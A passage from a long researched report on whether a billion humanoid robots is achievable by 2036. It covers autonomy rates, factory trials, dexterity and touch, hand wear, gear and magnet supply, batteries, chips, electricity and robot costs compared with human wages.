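| Gemini Robotics 2, picking up objects | Walking humanoid | 46–76% |
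| Gemini Robotics 2, five delicate tasks | Humanoid with five-fingered hands | 32–92% |
| Gemini Robotics 2, packing and insertion tasks | Fixed arms with two-fingered grippers | 74–90% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, tasks in *WorldLeague* | Simulation | 22% |

### Work in factories and warehouses

BMW and Figure ran one of the longest factory trials. Over ten months in 2025, Figure's previous robot picked up sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. It moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours and helped produce more than 30,000 cars, according to Salvador. That is about one part every 50 seconds and three parts per car. A full-time employee would have worked around 1,700 hours over the same period. BMW had to add safety barriers and improve the factory's wireless network.

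After the trial, BMW continued with humanoids and in June 2026 was expanding its tests in Spartanburg and Leipzig, according to eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026). But people were still faster than the humanoids in car factories that summer, Carscoops reported in *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

Robots can improve quickly at a single job. Maxam reported that Xiaomi's humanoids completed an eight-hour shift sorting parts at the company's electric car factory, and that their success rate had risen from 90.2 per cent in March 2026 to 98 per cent in July, which means they failed about a fifth as often. Even at 98 per cent, though, a robot handling one part a minute would fail about ten times per shift.

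Physical Intelligence (2026) published better information about how much human help robots need. It described a robot from the company Ultra that packed real customer orders for a full warehouse shift and worked autonomously 96.4 per cent of the time. The robot packed 165 items an hour, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). In an eight-hour shift, remote staff would have controlled it for about 17 minutes. If each intervention took 30 seconds, it would have needed help about once every 14 minutes.

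At that rate, one person could in theory look after 28 robots, although the real number would be lower because several would sometimes need help at once. A laundry-folding robot from another company, Weave, was autonomous 92 per cent of the time, so one person could look after at most 12. Adding Weave's own recordings to the model's early training halved the number of interventions. Ultra's robots work at packing stations and don't need legs, so the AI may be ready for some paid work before humanoid bodies are.

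### Separating autonomous work from remote control

Viewers cannot tell from a video whether a robot is acting autonomously, because a remotely controlled robot looks much the same. When Figure released a video of its robot tidying a living room, Musk publicly asked whether someone was operating it remotely. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, replied that it was fully autonomous, according to Particle.news' *Figure AI Posts Helix 02 Humanoid Demo Claiming Fully Autonomous Home Chores*. Even if a robot is autonomous, its video might show the best of many attempts, so the 420 trials are more informative than any demonstration.

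Some products combine autonomy with remote supervision. The company 1X plans to deliver its NEO home robot with only basic autonomy, and owners can book an expert to supervise it remotely during harder tasks, according to Salvador. This lets 1X sell the robot before it can do every task on its own, and presumably also provides training data. But the remote supervision requires paid staff, and strangers may be able to see inside customers' homes.

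Companies also measure autonomy in different ways. Figure's 56 per cent is the share of jobs that its robots finished without help, while Ultra's 96.4 per cent is the share of time when nobody was controlling the robot. A robot could be autonomous for 96 per cent of its shift and still need help with every long job.

AgiBot has proposed a measure that would allow fairer comparisons. O’Shei (2026), in *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments*, described it as a simple product:

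output = robots in use × autonomous hours × output per hour compared with a person

A thousand robots that each work autonomously for ten hours a day at half a person's speed would do 5,000 hours of human work a day, as much as 625 people on eight-hour shifts. O'Shei pointed out that the time a robot spends switched on can include interventions, resets and pauses to cool its joints. Comparing a robot with a person is also hard because people cope with changes in the job that can stop a robot.

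### How small errors add up

A robot can be very reliable at each step and still fail at long jobs. If a job has 50 steps and the robot does each one correctly 99 per cent of the time, its chance of finishing without an error is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent.

| Success rate on each step | Share of 50-step jobs finished without an error |
|---|---|
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 60% |
| 99.9% | 95% |
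| 99.99% | 99.5% |

Figure's robots may therefore be better at individual movements than their 56 per cent success rate suggests. If they put away all 14 toys that often, they must have handled each toy correctly about 96 per cent of the time.

The calculation assumes that any error ruins the job, but a robot that notices an error can often try again. If it can retry each failed step once, with the same 99 per cent chance of success, it will finish 99.5 per cent of 50-step jobs. Even if one error in ten cannot be corrected, such as dropping a glass, it will finish about 95 per cent.

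Learning to notice and correct mistakes can thus help a robot as much as learning to make 90% fewer. Robots have started to do this. In one of Figure's videos, the robot failed to grasp the last object on the floor, changed its angle and tried again, according to 智东西. When the AI in Ultra's robots cannot recover from a mistake, remote staff correct it, so a warehouse can use a robot that is not yet reliable enough to be left alone in a customer's home. The reliability a buyer needs also affects how soon a robot pays for itself.

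### Rodney Brooks's argument about touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the Roomba maker iRobot, doubts that these training methods will ever produce human-like dexterity. In September 2025, he wrote in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. If he is right, that use will begin after September 2035, leaving less than a year to reach Musk's billion. Brooks has an interest in this dispute too, since his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors' money.

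Brooks starts his argument with the successes of machine learning in speech, images and language. He says that engineers first put the data into a suitable form, although enthusiasts often say that a neural network learned everything from raw data. Speech software, for example, splits sound into frequency bands using methods that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs. Image software uses a network structure that researchers modelled on the visual systems of animals. Language models work with written words, which people invented to store and transmit speech.

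People have no established way to record what a hand feels, store it and play it back to someone else, so Brooks thinks robot makers are training their machines without the most important data. Tesla had workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras, and Figure was also relying on video. In his view, both companies were betting that video of moving hands is enough to train a robot.

Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden to show how much people depend on touch. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. A human hand has far more sensors for light pressure than any robot hand, about 17,000 in total, including about 1,000 in each fingertip.

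He also thinks robots are learning the wrong thing. Most systems learn which movement to make in response to what their sensors currently detect. People seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go, so a robot may need to learn both the plan and the adjustments. Some academic researchers are trying to collect better data. One group at MIT attached a robot hand to a glove. The wearer controls the robot's fingers and feels some of the forces on them, while touch sensors record the contact.

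### Results since Brooks's essay

Many of the best results of 2026 hardly test Brooks's argument. Benjie Holson, a colleague whom Brooks quotes, had already explained that folding towels and T-shirts requires little touch or finger control and a precision of only one to three centimetres. The shirt test and one of Figure's three chores are folding tasks of this kind, and picking up toys probably doesn't require much touch either.

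Holson had also proposed a more relevant "robot Olympics" of 15 tasks that any eight-year-old can do. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence announced that it had solved several difficult tasks after training its model further on them. In April 2026 its π0.7 model could make a peanut butter sandwich, turn a shirt inside out and drive through a door without that extra training. It could also peel vegetables and slice a zucchini, which require some control of force. It did all this with cameras and two-fingered grippers, so robots can evidently do more without a sense of touch than Brooks's argument suggests.

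Results with human-like hands are more favourable to him. Google DeepMind's robot was much better at unscrewing a light bulb than at screwing one in. This may be because screwing one in requires aligning the threads, which a person does by feel. The five-fingered hand also succeeded less than half of the time at tying a rubbish bag, using a dustpan and closing a ziplock bag. But the same model, controlling a two-fingered gripper, succeeded at precise insertion 89.6 per cent of the time. The difficulty may therefore come partly from controlling so many finger joints, as well as from the lack of touch.

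Some companies have responded by adding touch sensors. The fingertips of Figure's newest robot can detect forces as small as three grams, according to The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*. In demonstrations, the robot took a single pill out of a box and pushed 5 millilitres from a syringe. Figure described these results as early. They support Brooks's view that touch matters, but also suggest that robot makers can start collecting touch data much sooner than he expected.

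Other experts disagree about how long this will take. Scientific American contrasted Brooks's estimate with that of Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who in March 2025 called useful humanoids a "few-years-away problem". Nvidia sells chips to robot makers, so Huang has reason to be optimistic. In *‘The question is really just how long it will take’* (O'Brien, 2025), Cosima du Pasquier, who founded a company that develops touch sensing for robots, said that humanoids had "a very, very big hill to climb". A director at Google DeepMind also thought that true dexterity was distant and that robots learned less efficiently than people, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

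Brooks is probably right that matching human hands will take much longer than Musk expects. But Brooks's ten-year estimate for the first profitable humanoid looks too pessimistic. Jobs such as sorting parts and moving crates require little dexterity, and robots without human-like hands already pack orders for paying customers. There are far too few of these simple jobs for a billion robots, though, so the robots would also have to do much of the work that people still do by touch.

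Brooks expects plenty of humanoid robots 15 years from now, but he thinks they will look like neither people nor today's humanoids. If he is right, some of them may not count towards Musk's billion.

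## Can robot bodies be built by the hundred million?

The world has enough raw materials and electricity for a billion humanoid robots, but no company has yet shown that it can mass-produce a dexterous robot hand that survives years of hard work. Precision gears and rare-earth magnets are the next biggest problems, because a few companies make most of the gears and China makes most of the magnets. Batteries and electricity would be much easier to supply.

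### How a robot hand works

Musk said in October 2025 that the hand and forearm of Tesla's Optimus robot were harder to develop than the rest of it combined, according to the South Korean news site inews24 (박지은, 2026, *테슬라 로봇 손, 시계 조립하고 산딸기도 살며시*). A year later, Tesla had settled most of the robot's mechanical and electrical design but was still changing the hand, 易 reported.

Engineers describe a hand partly by its degrees of freedom, the independent ways in which its joints can move. A knuckle has two, because a finger can bend and move sideways. The human hand has 27 by a common count. Tesla doubled the number in its robot hand from 11 to 22 in 2024. More degrees of freedom allow more kinds of grip, but the robot must also adjust its force to suit an egg or a hammer.

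A human-sized hand has little room for the 20 or more motors needed to drive all these movements. Tesla's solution resembles human anatomy, in which many of the muscles that move the fingers are in the forearm and pull on tendons. TeslaMagz, a fan site, described a Tesla patent that puts 25 actuators in each forearm and runs three thin cables to each finger. (An actuator is the motor, gearing and sensors that move one joint.) Moving the motors out of the hand makes the hand lighter, so the robot can move it faster and does less damage when the hand bumps into something.

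The cables have to pull much harder than the fingertip pushes:

cable tension = fingertip force × finger length ÷ distance from the cable to the joint's centre

If a fingertip 8 centimetres from the knuckle presses with 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, and the cable runs 8 millimetres from the joint's centre, the cable's tension is 100 newtons. A cable that bends through 180 degrees on its way to the finger, with a friction coefficient of 0.1, loses about 27 per cent of its pull to friction. Cables also stretch with use, which makes it harder for the software to calculate the finger's exact position. And a cable can't push, so each joint needs a second cable or a spring to move it back.

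The motors need gears, because a small electric motor spins fast but weakly. A gearbox with a ratio of 100 to 1 makes the output 100 times slower and, apart from friction, 100 times stronger. As the gear teeth wear, they leave a little slack. Half a degree of slack at the knuckle lets the tip of an 8-centimetre finger move by 0.7 millimetres, enough to make a robot miss the start of a screw thread.

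Tesla has already abandoned at least one version of this design. Basenor, a company that sells Tesla accessories, reported in *Tesla Optimus Gen 3 Hand Patents Revealed* in April 2026 that version 3 of Optimus would not use the patented hand because, in Musk's words, it "ultimately didn't work". Counterpoint Research reports that the replacement also has 22 degrees of freedom.

### Why hands wear out

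In early December 2026 Tesla's British branch published a video of an Optimus hand fitting parts into a watch, picking up a raspberry and placing the last card on a house of cards. 박지은 said it was probably a concept video. Even if a real robot can do all this, a demonstration requires only a few dozen successful movements, whereas a robot that grips something every ten seconds for 20 hours a day makes about 216,000 grips a month and 2.6 million a year.

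On Tesla's call in October, Musk said the company still had to make sure the robot would not wear out after a month of use. According to Lambert, Musk explained that the fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but tough enough for constant wear. Human skin has to meet the same demands, but it replaces itself as it wears.

The touch sensors make this harder, because they work best near the surface, where the wear is worst. Tesla is developing a quickly replaceable "sensing glove" instead of building the sensors into the hand, according to *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot* (Tangermann, 2026). This is a sensible way to put the wear on a cheap part, but it doesn't reduce wear on the cables and gears underneath.

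Other companies have similar trouble. He Xiaopeng, the head of the Chinese carmaker XPeng, said in November 2025 that a robot hand lasted only about a month tightening screws in the company's factory. The Singaporean company Sharpa makes a hand, SharpaWave, that matches Tesla's 22 degrees of freedom and has a tiny camera and more than 1,000 touch-sensing points in each fingertip. At a trade show in January 2026, it picked up playing cards one at a time and played against visitors. The game showed good control, but it is a poor test of how long the hand would last in a factory because cards put almost no load on the fingers.

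Hands that wear out quickly would make a robot very expensive to run. Counterpoint estimated that an Optimus built in the second half of 2026 cost more than $60,000 to make, and that the hands accounted for nearly 20 per cent of the cost of its parts. A pair therefore costs about $12,000. Replacing both hands every month would cost $144,000 a year, more than most factory workers earn. If they lasted two years, they would cost $6,000 a year.

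The price of dexterous hands should fall a long way. 박지은 reported TrendForce's November 2026 forecast that the market for these hands would reach $6 billion in 2030, when makers would sell more than 2 million humanoids. That is about $3,000 per robot if every robot has such hands, or less if buyers also need many replacements. The robot forecast is also encouraging for Musk's prediction, because it is close to the 2.3 million sales that a steady path to a billion requires in 2030.

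Hand durability is an engineering problem rather than a physical limit. Industrial robot arms already run for years, although their gears are much bigger than those in a finger. Robot makers can also use simpler hands. A two-fingered gripper is enough for packing boxes and folding laundry, but relying on grippers reduces the number of jobs robots can do.

### Trouble on Tesla's production line

In September 2026, The Information's *Tesla's Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reported that Tesla had raised Optimus output about tenfold in recent months but was struggling with the hands, automated equipment and suppliers. According to Lambert's (2026) summary of the report, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, output rose from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August. Managers wanted an automated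 line that could make more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year.

By these figures, Tesla is closer to its Chinese competitors in production than in shipments. At 350 robots a week, it would make about 4,600 in a quarter, as many as AgiBot shipped in the third quarter of 2026. But Tesla keeps most of its robots for testing, training and data collection, so few of them appear in sales figures. The robots that work in its factories do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas.

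The report also described misaligned parts on the assembly line and suppliers that could not maintain quality as volumes rose. These are common problems in a new factory. A worker building a few dozen robots a week can push a slightly bent part into place or choose a better one from the box. An automated machine usually can't, so every part has to be nearly identical. The version Tesla intended to sell also has to meet stricter durability standards than the robots it was making in September.

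The tenfold increase shows that a determined company can raise output quickly while still solving problems. But Tesla designed the line for 20,000 a week, about fifty times its current output, and workers cannot adjust parts by hand at that speed.

### Joints, gears and screws

McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* breaks down the cost of a humanoid's parts, which now total $30,000 to $150,000 per robot. The table includes most of the hand under actuators and sensors.

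| Part | Share of parts cost | Supply |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 40–60% | Plenty of motors, but few makers of precision gears and screws |
| Sensors | 10–20% | Plenty of cameras, but few makers of force and touch sensors |
| Computers and control | 10–15% | Chips available, but no standard safety-certified system |
| Frame and other structure | 5–10% | Easy to standardise once designs settle |
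| Battery | 5–10% | Large existing industry |

Optimus has 28 actuators in its body, by McKinsey's count, plus 50 for the hands. Many body joints in humanoids use a strain-wave gear, which fits a large reduction in speed into a small space. It has a rigid ring with teeth on the inside and a thin, flexible steel cup with slightly fewer teeth on the outside. An oval plug turns inside the cup and presses its teeth against the ring at two opposite points. Each turn of the plug shifts the cup by the difference in the number of teeth, so:

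gear ratio = teeth on the cup ÷ (teeth on the ring − teeth on the cup)

With 200 teeth on the cup and 202 on the ring, the plug turns 100 times for each turn of the joint, and every point on the cup bends about 200 times. The steel therefore has to resist fatigue, and the teeth also have to be extremely accurate. A few companies make most of these gears, including Harmonic Drive and Nabtesco in Japan and Leaderdrive in China. Adding capacity requires special tools and measuring equipment, and customers test the gears for a long time before accepting them.

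Some robots also use planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into straight-line motion. Threaded rollers around the screw share the load, so it can carry more than an ordinary screw of the same size. McKinsey considers roller screws an even more serious bottleneck than strain-wave gears, because few companies make them and there are few substitutes.

Six-axis force sensors, which measure pushes and twists in every direction, are also scarce, because makers have to calibrate them carefully and have automated little of that work. Cars and consumer electronics use few of these sensors, so robot makers cannot draw on another industry's supply the way they can with cameras.

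The world would need to make 606 million robots in 2036. With 28 actuators in each body, they would require about 17 billion actuators. The 542,000 conventional industrial robots that companies installed in 2024 had about 3.3 million joints, assuming six per robot, so production of robot joints would have to grow about 5,000-fold. The hands would need another 30 billion small actuators. Small motors, at least, are a mature product, and the Japanese company Mabuchi alone makes well over a billion a year.

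Redesigning the joints to use other gearboxes could help. McKinsey notes that cycloidal drives, another type of compact gearbox, are easier to make in large numbers than strain-wave gears. A robot maker can also use ordinary planetary gears and accept a heavier or less precise joint. Such a joint would probably be good enough for a leg but less suitable for a wrist.

Joints also affect how much heat a robot produces and how long it can work. DIGITIMES reported in July 2025 that Tesla had built nearly 1,000 robots before pausing production, and that their joint motors overheated, their transmissions wore out quickly and their batteries ran down too soon. TrendForce attributed the short battery life mainly to inefficient motors and transmissions. A motor's force is roughly proportional to its current, but its heat is proportional to the square of the current, so doubling the force roughly quadruples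 the heat, even when the robot is standing still holding a heavy box.

### Why the slowest part sets the pace

A robot with 9,999 of its 10,000 parts is not finished. If a factory needs one of each part per robot, its output is:

robots per week = the smallest weekly supply of any part

If suppliers deliver enough of most parts for 20,000 robots a week but only 400 sets of one finger gear, the factory can make only 400 robots a week. Fixing the gear shortage might raise output only to 600, because another part would then become the limit.

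With so many parts, even very reliable suppliers cause frequent delays. If each of the 10,000 parts has a 99.99 per cent chance of arriving on time and in good condition in a given week, the chance that all of them do is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Carmakers manage tens of thousands of parts by keeping stocks, buying from several suppliers and using designs they have made for years. Stocks are risky for Optimus while Tesla is still changing the design, because redesigning a finger, for example, can make stored parts useless.

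On Tesla's July call, Musk said he expected output to follow an S-curve, with a long, flat beginning. "With Optimus, there is no supply chain," he said, according to AllMind's transcript, but he added that Tesla had built one up or made the parts itself. Counterpoint can therefore also be right that Tesla has a well-established supply chain. It reports that Tesla's main suppliers are expanding in China and elsewhere to support 20,000 robots a week.

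McKinsey explains why suppliers did not do this earlier. They do not want to build production lines for a few thousand robots, but robots will not become cheap enough to sell in large numbers until someone builds those lines. Robot makers are also still changing their designs and cannot promise to buy a fixed number of parts for years ahead. Most therefore design their own actuators or develop them with a partner.

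Tesla can afford to do more of this than a start-up can. It plans to make more of the parts for version 4 of its robot in-house, including circuit boards, and its suppliers are investing in robot parts such as flexible circuits and small metal pieces. Among other companies, one large car-parts supplier signed three agreements in five months to supply humanoid actuators, and the contract manufacturer Jabil builds Apptronik's Apollo robots.

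The lack of suppliers is thus mostly temporary, since orders and investment can fix it. But this takes time, and suppliers would have to expand as fast as the robot makers, ordering new machines long before anyone had sold the robots.

### Magnets and China

Compact robot motors use permanent magnets made from neodymium, iron and boron. Neodymium is one of the rare earths, a group of 17 metals that are fairly common in the ground but hard to separate from each other. Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths but store about a tenth as much magnetic energy for their size, so a motor that used them would have to be larger or use more current.

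Humanoids are usually estimated to contain 2 to 4 kilograms of magnets each. At 3 kilograms each, 606 million robots would need 1.8 million tonnes in 2036, about six times the roughly 300,000 tonnes the world now makes a year. To supply these robots as well as today's customers, magnet makers would have to increase output about sevenfold in ten years, or 21 per cent a year. World rare-earth mining grew by about 12 per cent a year in the six years to 2024, roughly doubling over that period.

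Magnets therefore seriously limit how fast robots can be built, but not how many can eventually be built. A billion robots would contain about a million tonnes of neodymium and the similar metal praseodymium, perhaps 5 or 6 per cent of the amount in known reserves. But a new mine often takes ten years or more to develop, and the refineries need experienced chemists and engineers. Using 1 kilogram per robot would reduce the required growth to about 12 per cent a year, a rate mining has recently achieved.

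Tesla announced in 2023 that it was developing a car motor without rare earths. A car has much more room for a bigger motor than a robot's wrist does. Robot makers might therefore use weaker magnets in the hips and knees and save the strongest ones for the arms and hands.

China has about 69 per cent of the world's rare-earth mining and 90 per cent of its magnet processing and refining, according to McKinsey. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. The list included dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep their strength when hot and are needed most in joints that tend to overheat. Musk has said that magnet shortages have affected Optimus production, according to McKinsey.

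China announced much broader controls in October 2025. The following month it suspended them until 10 November 2026 but kept the April licensing rules. A company that wants to build factories for millions of robots needs to know it can buy magnets for many years, and a one-year suspension gives it little assurance.

Western production would help, though not on the scale of Musk's forecast. The American company MP Materials plans to make 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year. At 3 kilograms per robot, that would supply about 3.3 million robots a year if it sold to no one else. Tesla's planned factories in Fremont and Austin would need 33,000 tonnes a year at full output.

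However, the controls are a much bigger problem for Tesla than for the worldwide forecast. Chinese companies make about 95 per cent of humanoid robots, and they do not need an export licence to buy magnets at home. They also benefit from China's electric-car industry, which uses many of the same motors, bearings and electronics. If the controls continue, a billion robots might still exist in 2036, but an even larger share would be Chinese-made. Foreign governments might then restrict imports of finished robots, which would reduce demand.

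### Batteries and chips

Tesla gave its 2022 prototype a 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery, and Figure chose the same capacity for a recent robot, which it expects to run for about five hours. That implies a power draw of about 460 watts when the robot is working hard. A larger battery would last longer, but the motors would have to carry the extra weight. Some makers swap batteries instead, and UBTech's Walker S2 can change its own in about three minutes.

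At 2.3 kilowatt-hours each, 606 million robots would need 1.4 terawatt-hours of batteries, less than the roughly 1.6 terawatt-hours of lithium-ion batteries that the world made in 2025. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.) Even if battery production grew by only 10 per cent a year, robots would use less than a third of it in 2036. A battery shortage is therefore unlikely to prevent what Musk forecasts, although robots would compete with cars and power grids for batteries.

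Replacing worn-out batteries would also use a lot of production capacity. A robot that averages 200 watts all day uses 4.8 kilowatt-hours a day, or about two full charges. If a battery lasts 2,000 charges, it needs replacing after a little over two and a half years. A billion robots would then need almost 0.9 terawatt-hours of replacement batteries every year.

Chips could be a more serious problem. Most humanoid makers buy ready-made AI computers, often from Nvidia. Tesla uses its own chips and plans to put a new one, AI5, in Optimus around April 2027. Musk has said AI5 fits within half the largest area that chipmaking machines can print at once, or about 430 square millimetres. At that size, one standard silicon wafer might yield 100 working chips, so one chip for each of 606 million robots would take about 6 million wafers a year. That is about 40 per cent of the wafers TSMC, the world's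 largest contract chipmaker, shipped in 2025, and many of those were for older, simpler chips.

Six million wafers a year is roughly the output of five very large chip factories. Companies could build them within ten years, but each would cost tens of billions of dollars. Also, only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Musk said in July that Tesla would not have enough AI chips to scale up Optimus without Terafab, a huge chip factory it is planning with SpaceX. Terafab would have to make processors and memory, and package the chips. Tesla has ordered equipment for a smaller development factory in Austin.

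A cheaper robot could use a smaller chip, especially if it does a single repetitive job. It might also send difficult decisions to a computer elsewhere in the building. But the AI that controls balance has to respond within thousandths of a second, so the robot needs some computing power on board.

| Resource | Amount per robot | What Musk's forecast requires | Current world supply | What would help |
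|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnets | 3 kg | 1.8 million tonnes in 2036 | About 300,000 tonnes a year | New mines and refineries, motors with smaller magnets |
| Batteries | 2.3 kWh | 1.4 TWh in 2036 | About 1.6 TWh a year | Growth already under way |
| Main AI chips | 430 mm² | 6 million wafers in 2036 | TSMC shipped about 15 million of all kinds in 2025 | New chip factories, smaller chips |
| Electricity | 200 watts on average | 1,750 TWh a year for a billion robots | About 31,000 TWh a year | More power stations, more efficient joints |

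### Electricity and Musk's warning

A robot that draws 460 watts for ten hours a day and almost nothing the rest of the time averages about 200 watts. For a billion robots:

200 watts × 1 billion = 200 gigawatts

200 gigawatts × 8,760 hours = 1,752 terawatt-hours a year

This is a little under 6 per cent of the electricity the world now generates. Musk claims that each robot will do the work of five people, which may require it to work 20 hours a day. Each robot would then average about 385 watts, and the robots' share would rise to about 11 per cent. Losses in chargers would add somewhat more.

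World electricity generation grows by about 1,000 terawatt-hours in a typical year. On a steady path to a billion, the robots sold in 2036 alone would use about that much, so generation would have to grow roughly twice as much as usual that year. This would be difficult in some places but is not a reason to think a billion robots impossible. One robot uses about as much electricity a day as an electric car needs to drive 30 kilometres, and most buildings could supply that from an ordinary socket. Owners could also charge many of the robots when electricity is plentiful.

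In the G20 speech where he predicted a billion robots, Musk also warned of a power shortage that would come much sooner. According to IANS (2026), he cited analysts who expected AI chips to need at least 15 gigawatts more power in 2027 than would be available. He said AI chip production was growing by 40 to 50 per cent a year, while available power outside China was growing by only 10 to 20 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, the ratio of chips to available power would double in three years. He must have meant power available to data centres, because total electricity generation grows much more slowly.

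In January, Musk had given an earlier date. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying in Davos that companies might be producing more chips than they could turn on "maybe even later this year".

A billion robots would use 13 times as much power as the shortfall Musk described, but their demand would be spread over millions of buildings, and most of it would come in the 2030s. A data centre can need hundreds of megawatts at a single site and may wait years for a grid connection or a gas turbine. Musk's warning about 2027 therefore does not contradict his forecast for 2036.

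A shortage of power for data centres could leave more chips for robots. AI companies that cannot power all the chips they buy may order fewer, and chipmakers could use the spare capacity to make robot chips. But robot makers also need data centres to train their models. If robots also relied on larger AI models running in data centres, and this took an extra 100 watts per robot, a billion robots would need 100 gigawatts, nearly seven times the shortfall Musk expects in 2027.

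His warning also applies least to China, which he excluded from his figure for power growth. China is by far the largest market for humanoid robots, so power shortages elsewhere would do little to slow the industry there.

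## Who would buy a billion humanoid robots?

Musk wants Optimus to cost $20,000 to $30,000. At that price, a humanoid robot would pay for itself in an American warehouse even at a fifth of a person's speed. Where labour costs $2 an hour, it would have to work faster than a person to pay for itself. Rich countries have fewer than a billion workers, so his forecast also depends on buyers in poorer countries and in homes. So far, customers have ordered far more robots than they have put to work.

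### What the robots cost now

Humanoid robots in 2026 cost from about $1,500 to $200,000. The table uses prices from China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026), ChinaTechNews' *China's Humanoid Robot Boom Moves to Mass Production* (2026) and AsiaOne's *China can build humanoids at scale* (2026), with yuan converted at 6.78 to the dollar. The figures for NEO and Digit come from sources introduced below.

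| Robot | Price | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Noetix Bumi | $1,500 | Consumers |
| Unitree R1 | From $4,000 | Unitree's cheapest humanoid |
| Booster K1 | From $4,400 | Entry-level model |
| Astribot T1 | From $13,300 | Industry |
| UBTech U1 | $17,700 to $146,000 | Companionship at home |
| 1X NEO | $20,000 | Housework |
| EngineAI, basic full-size model | $26,600 | Guarding, guiding visitors, shows |
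| Matrix-3 | $99,000 | Hotels and coffee chains |
| Agility Digit | About $200,000 | Warehouses and factories |

Some of these prices have fallen quickly. Unitree's humanoids sold for an average of 593,000 yuan in 2023 and 167,000 yuan in the first nine months of 2025, according to China Daily. But their average production cost fell only from 73,200 to 62,200 yuan, so nearly all of the price cut came out of Unitree's margin. Unitree still charged 2.7 times its production cost, so it has room for more cuts, but it can't repeat a fall of that size unless its robots become much cheaper to make.

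Agility Robotics expects the savings to come from mass production. The parts for one Digit cost about $150,000, and Agility aims for $75,000 when it makes 1,000 robots a year and $30,000 when it makes 10,000. Between those two targets, the cost falls by about 24 per cent each time output doubles. If Optimus followed the same curve from Counterpoint's estimate of $60,000, four doublings of output would bring that down to about $20,000. Tesla's Fremont line is designed for a larger increase than that, so Musk's price is plausible if the line works, although the curve is based only on Agility's targets.

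### When a robot is cheaper than a worker

An employer can compare a robot with a worker by calculating what the robot charges, in effect, for one hour's worth of human work:

cost per hour of work = (price ÷ years of life + upkeep + electricity + supervision) ÷ (hours worked per year × speed compared with a person)

Agility had to publish unusually detailed figures before it listed its shares in November 2026. *Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026), a venture investor's analysis, takes the following prices from the company's filing. A customer pays about $200,000 for a Digit robot, $20,000 for installation and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Agility assumes the robot lasts five years. Customers can also rent one for $8,500 a month. Sankar estimates that an American warehouse worker costs an employer $24 to $28 an hour, including taxes and benefits.

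The table below assumes two shifts a day, five days a week, or 4,000 hours a year. One person, paid the local wage, supervises 20 robots, and electricity costs 13 cents per kilowatt-hour. The cheaper robot costs $25,000 plus $5,000 for installation, and its upkeep costs the same percentage of its price as Digit's does. The wages outside the United States are assumptions.

| Place and wage | Robot's price | Yearly cost | Cost per hour at human speed | Speed needed to match a worker's cost |
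|---|---|---|---|---|
| American warehouse, $26 an hour | $200,000 | $85,400 | $21.40 | 82% of a person's |
| American warehouse, $26 an hour | $25,000 | $15,900 | $4.00 | 15% |
| Chinese factory, $7 an hour | $25,000 | $12,100 | $3.00 | 43% |
| Low-wage country, $2 an hour | $200,000 | $80,600 | $20.20 | 10 times a person's |
| Low-wage country, $2 an hour | $25,000 | $11,100 | $2.80 | 140% |

Whether a robot pays for itself depends most on the local wage. Electricity costs about $240 a year and makes almost no difference anywhere. In the United States, at Digit's present price, the outcome depends on the robot's hours and speed. A robot that matched a person's speed would repay its price in about three and a half years, but one working at half speed would wear out before repaying it. A robot working only one shift a day would have to be 1.6 times as fast as a person to pay for itself. Agility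 cannot control how many shifts its customers run, as Sankar points out, and a warehouse that is busy in December may need only one shift in February.

In the low-wage country, the decision to buy depends on the price. A robot as fast as a person would have to cost less than about $16,700, and one working at half speed less than about $6,200. The $15,000 robot that Morgan Stanley forecasts for poorer countries would be just cheap enough, but only if it kept up with a person for two shifts a day.

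In the best-documented warehouse job, robots do not yet seem to come close to matching human workers. GXO, a logistics company, has used Digit in Flowery Branch, Georgia, since 2024, and the robots took about 17 months to move 100,000 plastic crates. 钛媒体's *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026) calculated that this was 196 crates a day for the whole site, which is no more than one worker moves in a shift. A rented Digit running 20 hours a day costs $14 an hour, less than half the $30.50 an hour that Agility assumes for a worker. At a fifth of a person's speed, however, the robot would cost 2.3 times as much per crate.

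The robots may have been idle, rather than slow, for much of that time. GXO pays the same rent either way. Its chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, said the company had not yet made a return on its humanoids and expected one in a couple of years, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026).

Some narrow jobs look more promising. Nexithon Technologies also describes Chinese sewing robots that should pay for themselves in 18 months, and a robot that cut the time per seat-belt part from 18 seconds to 12.9. Employers who cannot find workers may also accept a robot that costs more than a wage, because the work would otherwise go undone. Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, told investors that older workers were retiring and younger ones were avoiding such jobs (O'Brien, 2026, *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*).

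### What a billion robots would cost

A billion robots at $20,000 each would cost $20 trillion, about a sixth of what the world economy produces in a year. The world's 90 million new cars a year cost $2.7 trillion at roughly $30,000 each, so the robots would cost as much as seven years of new cars.

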